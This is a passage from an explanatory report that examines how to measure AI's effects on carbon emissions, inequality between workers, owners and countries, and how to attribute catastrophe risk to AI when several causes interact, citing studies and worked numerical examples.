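A marginal rate still has to suit the size and duration of the change. The usual rate describes the effect of one more megawatt, but a large data centre may need a thousand and bring several other power plants into use. *One number per hour is not enough* found that the usual marginal figure misstated the effect of such a jump in 60% to 83% of hours. A data centre also runs for years, long enough for companies to build new plants because of it. *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid* (Gagnon and Cole, 2022) compared ways of estimating such effects and found that a long-run marginal rate, which includes changes in which plants are built and closed, did better than either the average or the short-run marginal rate. The long-run figure in the table is based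 on the mix of new plants. It is lower than the average, but only on the assumption that nobody would have built the renewable plants anyway.

Location can matter as much as the method. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Cote and Sun, 2025) simulates a year on the western American grid. Extra demand added few emissions in the Pacific Northwest, which has many dams, but often many in the coal-heavy states further inland. In the Sunbelt, the amount varied with the sunshine.

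Even the average method is easy to get wrong. Guidi and colleagues estimate that 403 large American data centres emitted about 45 million tonnes in a year, at 545 grams per kilowatt-hour, nearly 50% above the national average. But they also report that 38% of this electricity came from gas and 15% from coal. If gas emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and coal emits 930, that mix gives only about 300 grams per kilowatt-hour and a total of around 25 million tonnes. Based on these fuel shares, the data centres' electricity was probably cleaner than the national average.

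### When a company reports zero emissions

The zero in the table comes from certificates, which let a company claim the output of a wind or solar farm elsewhere. Spencer and Singh say data centre companies' long-term contracts for renewable power now equal almost half the sector's electricity use. Whether these purchases reduce the world's emissions depends on what would have happened without them.

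A company can buy enough solar power to match its yearly consumption and still run on gas every night. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) calls this the timing wedge. In its economic model, buying certificates separately from the electricity leads to essentially no new renewable plants, because most of the money goes to existing ones. Building clean generation and storage beside the data centre leads to the most new plants. A company's report of zero emissions is therefore close to accurate if it pays for a new plant that runs when the data centre needs power, but the figure means almost nothing if it buys certificates from an old wind farm.

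### Adding demand or displacing it

The negative figure in the table is for a data centre that takes over work from older ones. Spencer and Singh estimate that company server rooms use 1.89 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, mostly because of cooling, while the largest data centres use 1.13. A large centre using 1 TWh could therefore replace server rooms that used about 1.67 TWh, saving 0.67 TWh. Such moves help explain why data centres' electricity use grew little in the 2010s even though computing grew greatly. They offset little of AI's electricity use, because chatbots and video generators mostly do work that no server room did before.

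A different kind of displacement does apply to AI. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who think the supply of advanced memory chips limits the world to about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. If one company cancels a data centre, another may buy its chips, which would move emissions more than reduce them. If the cancelled centre would have run on gas and the other company's runs on coal, emissions rise by 530,000 tonnes a year. This reasoning holds only while chips are the main limit, and only for single projects. If every company built less, emissions would be lower.

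### What AI could save, and what it could add

The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times what it expects data centres to emit. The tools would make factories more efficient, plan vehicle routes and adjust heating in buildings. The estimate covers only the sectors that use energy, so it leaves out new discoveries and uses in energy supply, such as finding methane leaks at oil and gas sites.

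*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions avoided a year by 2035 in just three sectors, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes added by data centres and AI.

| Sector | What AI is assumed to achieve by 2035 | Yearly saving, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Up to 20% more output from the same solar and wind capacity | 1.8 |
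| Meat and dairy | Substitutes' market share rises from 8–14% to 18–50% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More sharing, and electric adoption 25–28 percentage points higher | 0.5–0.6 |

To estimate adoption, Stern and colleagues rate how affordable, attractive and accessible each product would be in 2035, with and without AI. They convert the ratings into market shares using curves that show how similar technologies spread in the past. This is the right kind of comparison because it subtracts the adoption they expect without AI. But the ratings with AI are judgements about products that don't exist yet. More than half of the total emissions saving in the upper estimate comes from meat and dairy substitutes, which it assumes AI will help make tastier and as cheap as the originals.

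The electricity figure also looks optimistic. AI can't change how often the wind blows, so it can raise output only by reducing breakdowns and wasted power, and many grids already use most of the wind and solar power available to them. But Stern and colleagues probably also overstate data centres' emissions, since they assume grids get no cleaner in some respects and ignore companies' contracts for renewable power.

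They also leave out uses of AI that increase emissions. Spencer and Singh note that companies already use AI to find and extract oil and gas. If this lowered costs enough for the world to burn 1% more oil, or about a million more barrels a day, it would add nearly 160 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, at about 0.43 tonnes per barrel. That is almost half the projected emissions of all data centres in 2035. The increase would be much smaller if the extra oil only replaced oil from other wells. Counting a company's methane repairs as an AI saving while ignoring its extra oil would give a misleading total.

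Materials research might reduce emissions the most in the long run, but nobody can say by how much. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emission cuts needed for net zero by 2050 must come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. They also mention GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, some of which could be useful in batteries or solar panels. These materials can't reduce emissions until somebody makes them, finds that they work and builds factories to produce them.

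AI can also reduce the harm from climate change without cutting emissions. For example, Google's flood forecasts warn people in more than 80 countries up to five days ahead. Better warnings make disasters less severe, a benefit that is left out if we count only tonnes of emissions.

### Growth and politics

If AI makes workers more productive, people will have more money and spend some of it on things that use energy. Spencer and Singh start from economic modelling in which AI raises the world's output by 1.3% to 3.8% in 2035. They estimate this would raise energy demand by 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules (an exajoule is about 278 TWh). The low end matches the current energy demand of the United Kingdom and the high end that of Japan.

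Energy demand rises less than output because much of the growth would come from office work in rich countries. If emissions rose in proportion to energy demand, they would still increase by roughly 320 to 910 million tonnes a year, which is about as much as data centres emit and possibly considerably more. Cleaner energy would make the increase smaller. Spencer and Singh find that energy policy and technology affect future demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

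Political effects are harder to estimate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen plausibly worry that AI-driven polarisation makes climate laws harder to pass, but they give no figure. The race for AI may also lead governments to favour any source of electricity that is quick to build. AFP's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports that President Trump created a council to boost electricity production, hoping to keep ahead of China in AI. But technology companies are also paying for new kinds of clean power. Spencer and Singh count agreements for 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors at the end of 2025, up from 25 a year earlier, though the first are unlikely to run before about 2030.

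### Will the savings outweigh the emissions?

One way to test the claim is to calculate how much of the IEA's possible saving of 1.4 billion tonnes would offset AI's own emissions in 2035.

| Added emissions counted | Million tonnes in 2035 | Share of the possible saving needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, central projection | 350 | 25% |
| Data centres, fast growth | 500 | 36% |
| Central projection plus low economic boost | 670 | 48% |
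| Central projection plus high economic boost | 1,260 | 90% |

These sums are crude, and Spencer and Singh warn against combining such estimates into a single net effect because some are much more reliable than others. The sums still show that the claim is fairly easy to satisfy if it covers only data centres, and much harder if it includes growth. They count all data centre emissions as AI's, which makes the test a little too strict.

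Comparing savings with emissions in 2035 alone is too lenient, because CO₂ accumulates. If the savings grew steadily from zero in 2024, the world would need to achieve about 40% of the possible saving, instead of 25%, to offset everything data centres emitted from 2024 to 2035.

Some of the savings would happen without AI. Ordinary software can plan delivery routes and control heating, and electric cars were getting cheaper anyway. Stern and colleagues expect AI to have little effect on how much solar and wind power people install, because both are already cheap. If 40% of the IEA's possible saving would have come from older methods, at most 840 million tonnes would be due to AI. That would still offset the 350 million tonnes from data centres, but not the 1,260 million with a strong economic boost.

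Other savings depend on policy. AI can work out a more efficient fuel mix for a cement plant, but the owner may not adopt it unless the law or the price of fuel gives them a reason to. The tools also need data, and Spencer and Singh report that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption, and warns that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Savings can also be lost, for instance if self-driving cars draw people away from trains and buses.

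Even if AI prevents more emissions than it causes, that doesn't justify every data centre. Much of the software that forecasts wind or controls heating needs far less computing power than a leading chatbot, so a country could get most of these savings without building most of the new data centres. The case for building a particular centre depends on what people will do with it and what they would have done otherwise.

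Under current policies, AI is more likely to raise emissions by 2035 than to lower them. If AI produced no emissions savings, fast data centre growth and a strong economic boost would together add about 1.4 billion tonnes a year, or 4% of today's emissions from burning fuel. In the central projection, data centres alone would add 1%.

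## Does AI widen inequality, and compared with what?

Unlike carbon emissions, which can be added up in tonnes, inequality has no single unit. AI could change the gaps between workers, between workers and the owners of capital (such as company shares, buildings and computers), and between rich and poor countries. It could narrow one gap while widening another. For example, office assistants' pay could catch up with lawyers' while AI companies' shareholders moved further ahead of both.

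### Three gaps that were already changing

All three gaps were changing before ChatGPT, the first widely used AI chatbot, came out in November 2022. Their size in 2022 is therefore not enough to estimate how large they would be today without AI.

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Barr says some earlier waves of technology mainly helped workers with more skill and education. Barr thinks the internet probably increased inequality too, because it helped accountants more than construction workers. But the pay gap between American graduates and other workers has grown more slowly in recent decades, so extending the older trend to today would set the baseline too high.

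The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay. In the United States it was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Much of the fall came before generative AI. *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (Jayakumar, 2026) quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that in 2022 the share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, and that it had declined in other countries too.

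The UN Development Programme's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) describes half a century in which inequality between countries tended to fall, as many poorer ones gradually caught up in income, health and education.

### How AI can change pay

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) distinguishes three ways AI can change work. AI can automate a task so that nobody has to do it, augment workers so that everyone does the task faster, or simplify the task so that people with less skill can do it. In an insurance office, AI might approve routine claims by itself, help all the staff write letters faster, and let a clerk without legal training check a contract. Simplification narrows pay gaps the most because it lets lower-paid people compete for better-paid jobs.

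Experiments suggest that AI often helps weaker workers most. Barr describes one in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first unaided and then with AI. AI cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and the people who had done worst unaided improved most. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that AI also narrowed the gap between people with more and less education. The less educated still did worse in a follow-up exercise without AI, so they had not learned the skills that AI had made up for.

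A smaller gap in output doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in pay. The experiments hold employment fixed, whereas a real employer might need fewer beginners once each one produces more. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) also shows that inequality can first fall and then rise as AI improves. Suppose Ana and Ben both write reports and advise clients, and each person's output is the sum of their scores for the two tasks. Ana scores 2 for writing and 8 for advice, while Ben scores 10 and 4. Each hands the writing to AI if it writes better than they do.

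| AI's writing score (invented) | Ana's output | Ben's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 + 8 = 10 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 | 12 + 4 = 16 | 4 |

An experiment with the weaker AI would suggest that AI makes people equal, but the stronger AI makes Ben's writing skill worthless and puts Ana ahead.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the effect on pay by adding AI to a model of the American labour market in which people can change jobs and learn new skills. In their middle scenario, average pay rises by 28% and the 90–10 ratio falls by 24%, for example from 5 to 3.8. This ratio is the pay of someone who earns more than 90% of workers divided by the pay of someone who earns more than only 10%. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises a different model, by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, in which poorer groups also gain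 more on average.

However, less skilled workers have been slower to take up AI. Barr cites a survey in which 43% of American workers with a graduate degree had used it in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high school education. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the 90–10 ratio falls by only 15% and average pay rises by just 0.3%.

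These results compare an economy with AI to the same modelled economy without it, so a pandemic or a change in interest rates can't distort them. They do depend on ratings of what AI can do in each task, which Althoff and Reichardt obtained from language models and checked against experts and experiments. They also leave out the profits from owning AI, since they cover only wages.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

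Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied what has happened to real jobs, using the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They first published their results in August 2025 and extended them a year later with data through June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could speed up.

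From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms grew by about 6%.

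This gap is more between age groups than between rich and poor. Exposed occupations pay better than average, so a shortage of openings in them could even narrow the pay gap between graduates and others, while leaving new graduates worse off than people who started a few years earlier.

The payroll records may also exaggerate the national change, because they come mostly from larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed group of young workers fell behind the least exposed by about 13 percentage points in these records, but by only 2 in the government's large American Community Survey.

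### Three answers from the same jobs

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use government employment records from 21 states. Their figures give these changes in employment between the year before ChatGPT came out and the end of 2025:

| Age | Exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

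The loss for young workers in exposed industries depends on the comparison:

- Compared with their own earlier level, their employment fell by 13%.
- Compared with young workers in other industries, it fell by 20% (0.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 0.80).
- Older workers in exposed industries also fell behind, by about 5%. After allowing for this, the young workers' loss is 16% (0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84).

The 20% figure excludes anything that affected all young workers equally, such as a general shortage of first jobs. The 16% figure also excludes anything that affected exposed industries at every age, such as weak demand for their products. If AI reduced older workers' employment too, the 16% figure leaves out part of AI's effect.

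Meng and Chen made the same calculation for earlier recessions. Young workers' employment in these industries fell by about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, before generative AI existed. A decline of this size can therefore have other causes. However, exposed industries also cut older workers' jobs after those recessions, whereas recently they appear to have kept them.

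The result also depends on the method of averaging. In a national household survey, Meng and Chen find a relative decline of about 12% when they compare national totals. The decline shrinks to about 2%, which could be due to chance, when they give every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

### How interest rates can look like AI

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing costs more, firms often postpone hiring, and this hurts young people most because more of them are looking for a first job.

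A hiring slowdown could make it look as if AI had replaced beginners, even if no firm used AI. Suppose that everyone aged 22 to 25 in an occupation joined it within the past four years. If firms hired a fifth fewer people over those four years, employment in this age group would end up about a fifth lower, while employment of 45-year-olds would barely change. Youth employment could fall more in jobs exposed to AI than in others, because people often enter exposed jobs after university, whereas many young workers in other jobs started at 18 and may have been hired before the slowdown.

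Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. Their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed young workers fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The test isn't decisive, because their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and captures manufacturing better than office work.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) finds a larger role for interest rates. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, and up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to monetary policy. That would still leave about nine of the 12 points unexplained. Tucker also found that hiring dropped suddenly when ChatGPT came out, which is hard to explain by interest rates. But the drop is also surprisingly fast for an effect of AI, since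 few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, their estimate halves, from 18 to 9 points. Part of the original estimate may therefore reflect something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the textbook knowledge that universities teach.

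The starting date matters too. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, during a boom early in the pandemic. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Someone who started counting in mid-2020 might blame AI for all 30 points, although about 13 of them only reversed the earlier rise.

The decline has continued well below the pre-pandemic level and long after interest rates peaked, so AI is probably one of its causes. But neither the 19% nor the 16% measures AI's effect.

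### Why a Danish study found so little

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software development, marketing and office work. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

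The study found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero, and ruled out any larger than 2%. Earnings of chatbot users who moved to a new occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people moved to change the average.

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI had declined in Denmark as well, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This counts against the idea that firms using AI were replacing beginners, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the whole occupation. If companies start writing their own advertisements with AI, a marketing agency that avoids AI may lose as many customers as one that uses it, and comparing the two agencies would then show no difference even though AI had hurt both.

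Some workers in the comparison group also used AI. Where employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had still used chatbots at work. American studies of firms that adopt AI have produced conflicting results. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower hiring of junior staff and another that found more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

The Danish records are strong evidence that using a chatbot had little effect on people's pay in the first two years, but they are much weaker evidence about today, because they end in December 2024 and AI has improved greatly since.

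### Workers and owners

Workers' pay can rise while their share of output, the labour share, falls. Suppose output grows from 100 to 130 and the labour share drops from 60% to 50%. Workers' income would rise from 60 to 65, and owners' income from 40 to 65. A milder version of this has happened in the United States, where real hourly pay rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while the labour share fell to a record low.

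AI could lower the labour share further if firms replaced staff with software and computers, because the income would go to the owners of that technology. Barr notes that the poorer half of American households own less than 3% of the country's wealth and the richest tenth own 59%. If capital income were divided in the same proportions, the poorer half would receive less than $3 of every extra $100.

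Ownership could also become more concentrated. Companies with the most data and computing power can build better AI models, then use them to speed up their own research. In a model of Asian economies from *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), the shift of income towards capital also favours older households with assets over young workers who live on their pay.

The record low is poor evidence that AI has already had this effect. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones in how it follows the business cycle and in how much of it comes from some parts of the economy growing at the expense of others. Haver Analytics, a data company, uses a somewhat different measure and estimates that the share fell by about eight percentage points between 2000 and 2022. It says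 a further decline caused by AI "hasn't happened yet".

### Rich and poor countries

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled the world economy for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *The Global Impact of AI*. They assumed that AI raises productivity more in regions where it affects a larger share of jobs, where digital networks, skills and laws are better, and where the technology is available. The table gives the increase in output after ten years, compared with the same modelled world without AI.

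| Region | High-growth scenario | Low-growth scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

AI raises incomes in every region but widens the gap between them. Suppose a rich country starts with 20 times the income per person of a poor one, and without AI the poor country would grow one percentage point a year faster than the rich one. After ten years without AI, the ratio would be about 18.1. If AI added 5.4% to the rich country's income and 2.7% to the poor one's over that time, the ratio would be about 18.6. A before-and-after comparison would show inequality falling from 20 to 18.6, although it would have fallen further, to 18.1, without AI.

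On these figures, AI slows the poor country's catch-up but doesn't reverse it. The reversal UNDP warns of would need a much larger effect, such as AI replacing the call-centre and office work that rich countries now buy from poorer ones.

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI in some rich countries, compared with close to 5% in many low-income ones. Wider access alone may not be enough for poorer countries to catch up. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, find that countries have narrowed gaps in schooling and capital more easily than gaps in productivity. They estimate that a country in the least productive group takes about 65 years on average to leave it if its people's skills and education are below a certain threshold, but about 25 years if they are above it. AI could help such countries by making learning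 cheaper, or hurt them by mostly benefiting firms that already have skilled staff.

*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2026) links the observed growth of industries between 2022 and 2023 to their exposure to AI and their country's readiness for it, and concludes that AI is likely to widen income gaps in the near term. Chatbots had barely spread by then, so other changes may explain much of the pattern. The case that AI widens the gap between countries therefore still rests mainly on economic models.

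### If AI could do every job

These models assume that employers still need people, as they always have. When machines took over some tasks, output grew and firms needed workers for the rest. If AI and robots could do every job as well as a person, employers would no longer need people. An employer wouldn't pay someone $30 an hour for work that a machine did equally well for $2, so that person could earn at most $2 an hour.

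Income would then come almost entirely from property, and differences in wealth could compound. Suppose one family has $1 million, earns 10% a year on it and reinvests most of this, so its wealth grows by 8% a year. Another family has $10,000 and spends everything it earns. After 20 years the first has about $4.66 million and the second still has $10,000, so the first family has gone from being 100 times as rich as the second to 466 times as rich. Poor countries would also lose one of their main economic advantages, cheap labour.

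One reply is that technology creates new jobs. Barr warns against the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. For example, spreadsheets took over the simplest parts of accounting, but firms still employ accountants. This is a good reply to fears about partial automation, but it is weaker against full automation because AI could do the new jobs too, except where customers insist on a human nurse, priest or musician.

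Governments could also redistribute the gains. Suppose automation raises output from 100 to 500 and cuts the labour share from 60% to 10%. Workers' income falls from 60 to 50, while owners' income rises from 40 to 450. A 10% tax on owners' income, paid out to workers, would raise the workers' total to 95, well above the original 60. The gains would be large enough to compensate workers, but workers whom nobody needs to employ can't strike to demand a share, and owners may move their capital abroad. Che and colleagues add that redistribution reduces efficiency. A tax in the United States would also help workers in Kenya only if Americans chose to share the proceeds.

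Falling prices would help as well. If someone's income halves but prices drop by 60%, they can buy 25% more than before. Land may not get cheaper, though, so rent could absorb much of the gain. Lower prices would also do more to reduce poverty than inequality, because they help the rich too.

Pay data from 2026 and the experiments in which AI helped weaker workers catch up can't settle this argument, because both come from an economy that still needs workers.

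### When inequality becomes a large-scale risk

Wider inequality is a large-scale risk in itself if it means hundreds of millions of people losing their livelihoods, or a small group gaining lasting control over everyone else. Full automation makes such control more plausible, because rulers who don't need people's work or taxes have less reason to listen to them. But inequality can also widen without causing a catastrophe. If AI doubled rich people's incomes and raised everyone else's by 10%, nobody would be poorer, and people disagree about whether that would be a harm at all.

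Inequality is a risk factor when it does harm mainly through something else, sometimes as one part of a chain of crises. A country too poor to run disease laboratories may miss an outbreak that then spreads worldwide, and workers who have lost their jobs may elect a government that abandons arms control.

Some of these dangers depend more on people's absolute income than on their income relative to others. In the high-growth scenario of Cerutti and colleagues, low-income countries fall further behind the United States but still end up 2.7% richer than they would be without AI. If they spent some of that extra income on disease laboratories, they would be less likely to miss an outbreak, even as inequality between countries rose.

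## How can harm be attributed to AI when several causes act together?

Suppose AI puts people out of work, angry voters respond by electing a government that abandons arms control, and a border dispute then turns into a nuclear war. AI, the voters and the dispute all helped cause the war. The question of how much of the danger came from AI has several correct answers, which suit different purposes.

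An invented example shows why. Its two causes are AI and high international tension, in which the great powers distrust each other and expect a war. The table gives the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low tension | 1% | 2% |
| High tension | 3% | 8% |

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

In a world with both causes, the risk is 8%. Removing AI would lower it to 3%, a drop of 5 percentage points, or 62.5% of the risk. Removing the tension instead would lower it to 2%, a drop of 6 points, or 75%. The two shares add up to 137.5%. The two drops add up to 11 points, but removing both causes would lower the risk by only 7 points, to 1%.

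The savings overlap because some catastrophes need both causes. An AI system might misread sensor data, for instance, and leaders might act on the false warning only because they already expected an attack. Removing either cause would prevent that war. The full 8% splits into four parts:

8% = 1% (neither cause) + 1% (AI alone) + 2% (tension alone) + 4% (interaction)

Removing AI lowers the risk by 1 + 4 points and removing tension lowers it by 2 + 4, so adding the two reductions counts the 4-point interaction twice. The Federation of American Scientists' formula leads to similar overlaps because it multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence.

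Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have long dealt with this problem. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate it with invented rates of head and neck cancer. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 (67%), which adds up to 142%. With more causes the total could be higher still, and they note that it has "no upper limit".

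A single case of cancer can require both smoking and asbestos exposure, so attributing a large share of cancer to smoking doesn't rule out attributing a large share to work. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Some critics overlooked this overlap and replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already explained so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. For the same reason, showing that tension accounts for 75% of the risk of nuclear war would not limit AI's share to 25%.

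### Dividing the interaction between the causes

Giving each cause a single number without counting anything twice requires dividing the 4 points of interaction among the causes. The Shapley division, a method from game theory designed for sharing the proceeds of a joint project among partners, adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds.

| Order | AI adds | Tension adds |
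|---|---|---|
| AI first, then tension | 1 point | 6 points |
| Tension first, then AI | 5 points | 2 points |
| Average | 3 points | 4 points |

The averages add up to 7 points. With two causes, the method assigns each cause what it adds alone plus half of the interaction.

*A Balanced Multimodal Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Robust Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, a medical paper that uses the same method, lists four conditions, and only this division meets all of them. The shares must add up to the total, and causes that contribute equally in every combination must get equal shares. A cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. Finally, a cause's share of two combined totals, such as the risks of war and of a pandemic, must equal the sum of its shares of each.

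The result depends on how the analyst counts the causes, even though these conditions sound fair. Suppose high tension requires both an arms race and a border dispute. If the analyst counts these as two causes, there are six possible orders. AI adds 5 points in the two orders where it comes last and 1 point in the other four, so its average falls from 3 points to about 2.3, although nothing about AI or the world has changed. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse*, which uses the method to study why people struggle to correct decisions made by algorithms, sensibly treats its Shapley shares as an allocation and "not as a causal claim".

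### Choosing a policy or assigning responsibility

A government deciding what to change needs to know how much harm each change would prevent. In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, Lee and Wu (2023) attribute 19.7% of oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the interaction of the two and 34.7% to neither. A campaign that persuaded everyone to stop chewing betel quid would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, because it would remove both the 18.5% from chewing alone and the 27.1% from the interaction. Counting only the 18.5% would greatly undervalue the campaign.

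A government planning several changes also has to consider their order. Suppose restricting AI and ending the tension each cost $10 billion, and the government will pay up to $3 billion for every percentage point of risk removed. Either policy is worth its cost alone, because restricting AI would save 5 points, worth $15 billion, and ending the tension would save 6, worth $18 billion. But once the government has ended the tension, restricting AI saves only 1 point and is no longer worth $10 billion. Epidemiologists use the term "sequential attributable fraction" for the share a cause accounts for after other causes have been removed. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) also averages this share over every order of removal, which amounts to a Shapley division.

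The Shapley figures are more useful for dividing costs. If AI companies and hostile governments had to pay into a fund for victims, charging them for 3 and 4 points respectively would cover the added risk exactly once, while charging them for 5 and 6 would collect too much. But the calculation can't establish blame, which also depends on who knew about the danger and who could have prevented it. It is also a poor guide to policy, because removing AI would lower the risk by 5 points in the tense world and 1 point in the calm world, not by 3 in either.

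### Why AI's marginal risk changes with the world around it

AI adds 1 point of risk in the calm world and 5 in the tense one, even if the AI systems are identical. Its marginal risk therefore depends on how tense the world is, so a baseline has to specify the level of tension as well as whether AI is present. The end of New START, for instance, may have made existing AI systems more dangerous without any change to the systems.

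Rothman and Greenland make the same point about disease with an example about chickens. Some strains develop yellow legs, but only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one, and concludes that the cause is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the cause is diet. Similarly, an analyst who compared calm and tense years in a world where AI is widespread could attribute nearly all the harm to tension, while one who compared countries with and without AI during a crisis could attribute it to AI.

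If nobody knows how tense the world will be, the marginal risk is the average of what AI adds at each level of tension, weighted by probability. With a 10% chance of high tension, AI adds 1.4 points (90% × 1 + 10% × 5). With a 50% chance, it adds 3 points.

AI may also affect that chance. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a change in diet can lower blood pressure, so an analyst who removes a bad diet from the calculation but leaves blood pressure as it was will miss part of the benefit. Suppose that rivalry over AI raises the chance of high tension from 20% to 50%:

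| World | Chance of high tension | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 50% | 5.0% |
| Without AI, tension unchanged | 50% | 2.0% |
| Without AI, tension also lower | 20% | 1.4% |

AI's full contribution is 3.6 points. An analyst who held tension constant would find only 3.0 and would miss the 0.6 points that come from AI's effect on tension between states.

### How climate scientists handle the same problem

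Climate scientists ask how much human activity contributed to a particular heatwave or flood. As *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) explains, they commonly compare the probability of such an event in the actual climate with its probability in a world without human emissions and changes in land use. *Reviewing climate change attribution in UK natural hazards and their impacts* (2024) describes two ways to report the result:

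risk ratio = actual probability ÷ counterfactual probability

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − (counterfactual probability ÷ actual probability)

For AI in the tense world, the risk ratio is about 2.7 (8 ÷ 3) and the fraction is 62.5%. In the calm world, the ratio is 2 and the fraction is 50%.

Climate scientists took these ideas from epidemiology and environmental law, according to *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017). Epidemiologists can compare thousands of patients, but climate scientists have only one Earth to study, so they use physical models to simulate the world without emissions and check these models against past weather.

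Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, went further and divided responsibility for 213 heatwaves among 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. The effect of one producer's emissions depends on how warm the world already is, so they calculated each contribution twice, first by removing the producer's emissions from the actual world and then by adding them to a world without emissions from any of the 180, and averaged the results. With only two causes, this average is the Shapley division. For AI, removing it gives 5 points and adding it gives 1, so the average is 3.

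The study reports that even the smallest producer made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely as before industrialisation. Ratios this large can arise when the baseline probability is close to zero, so they don't show how many percentage points the producer added.

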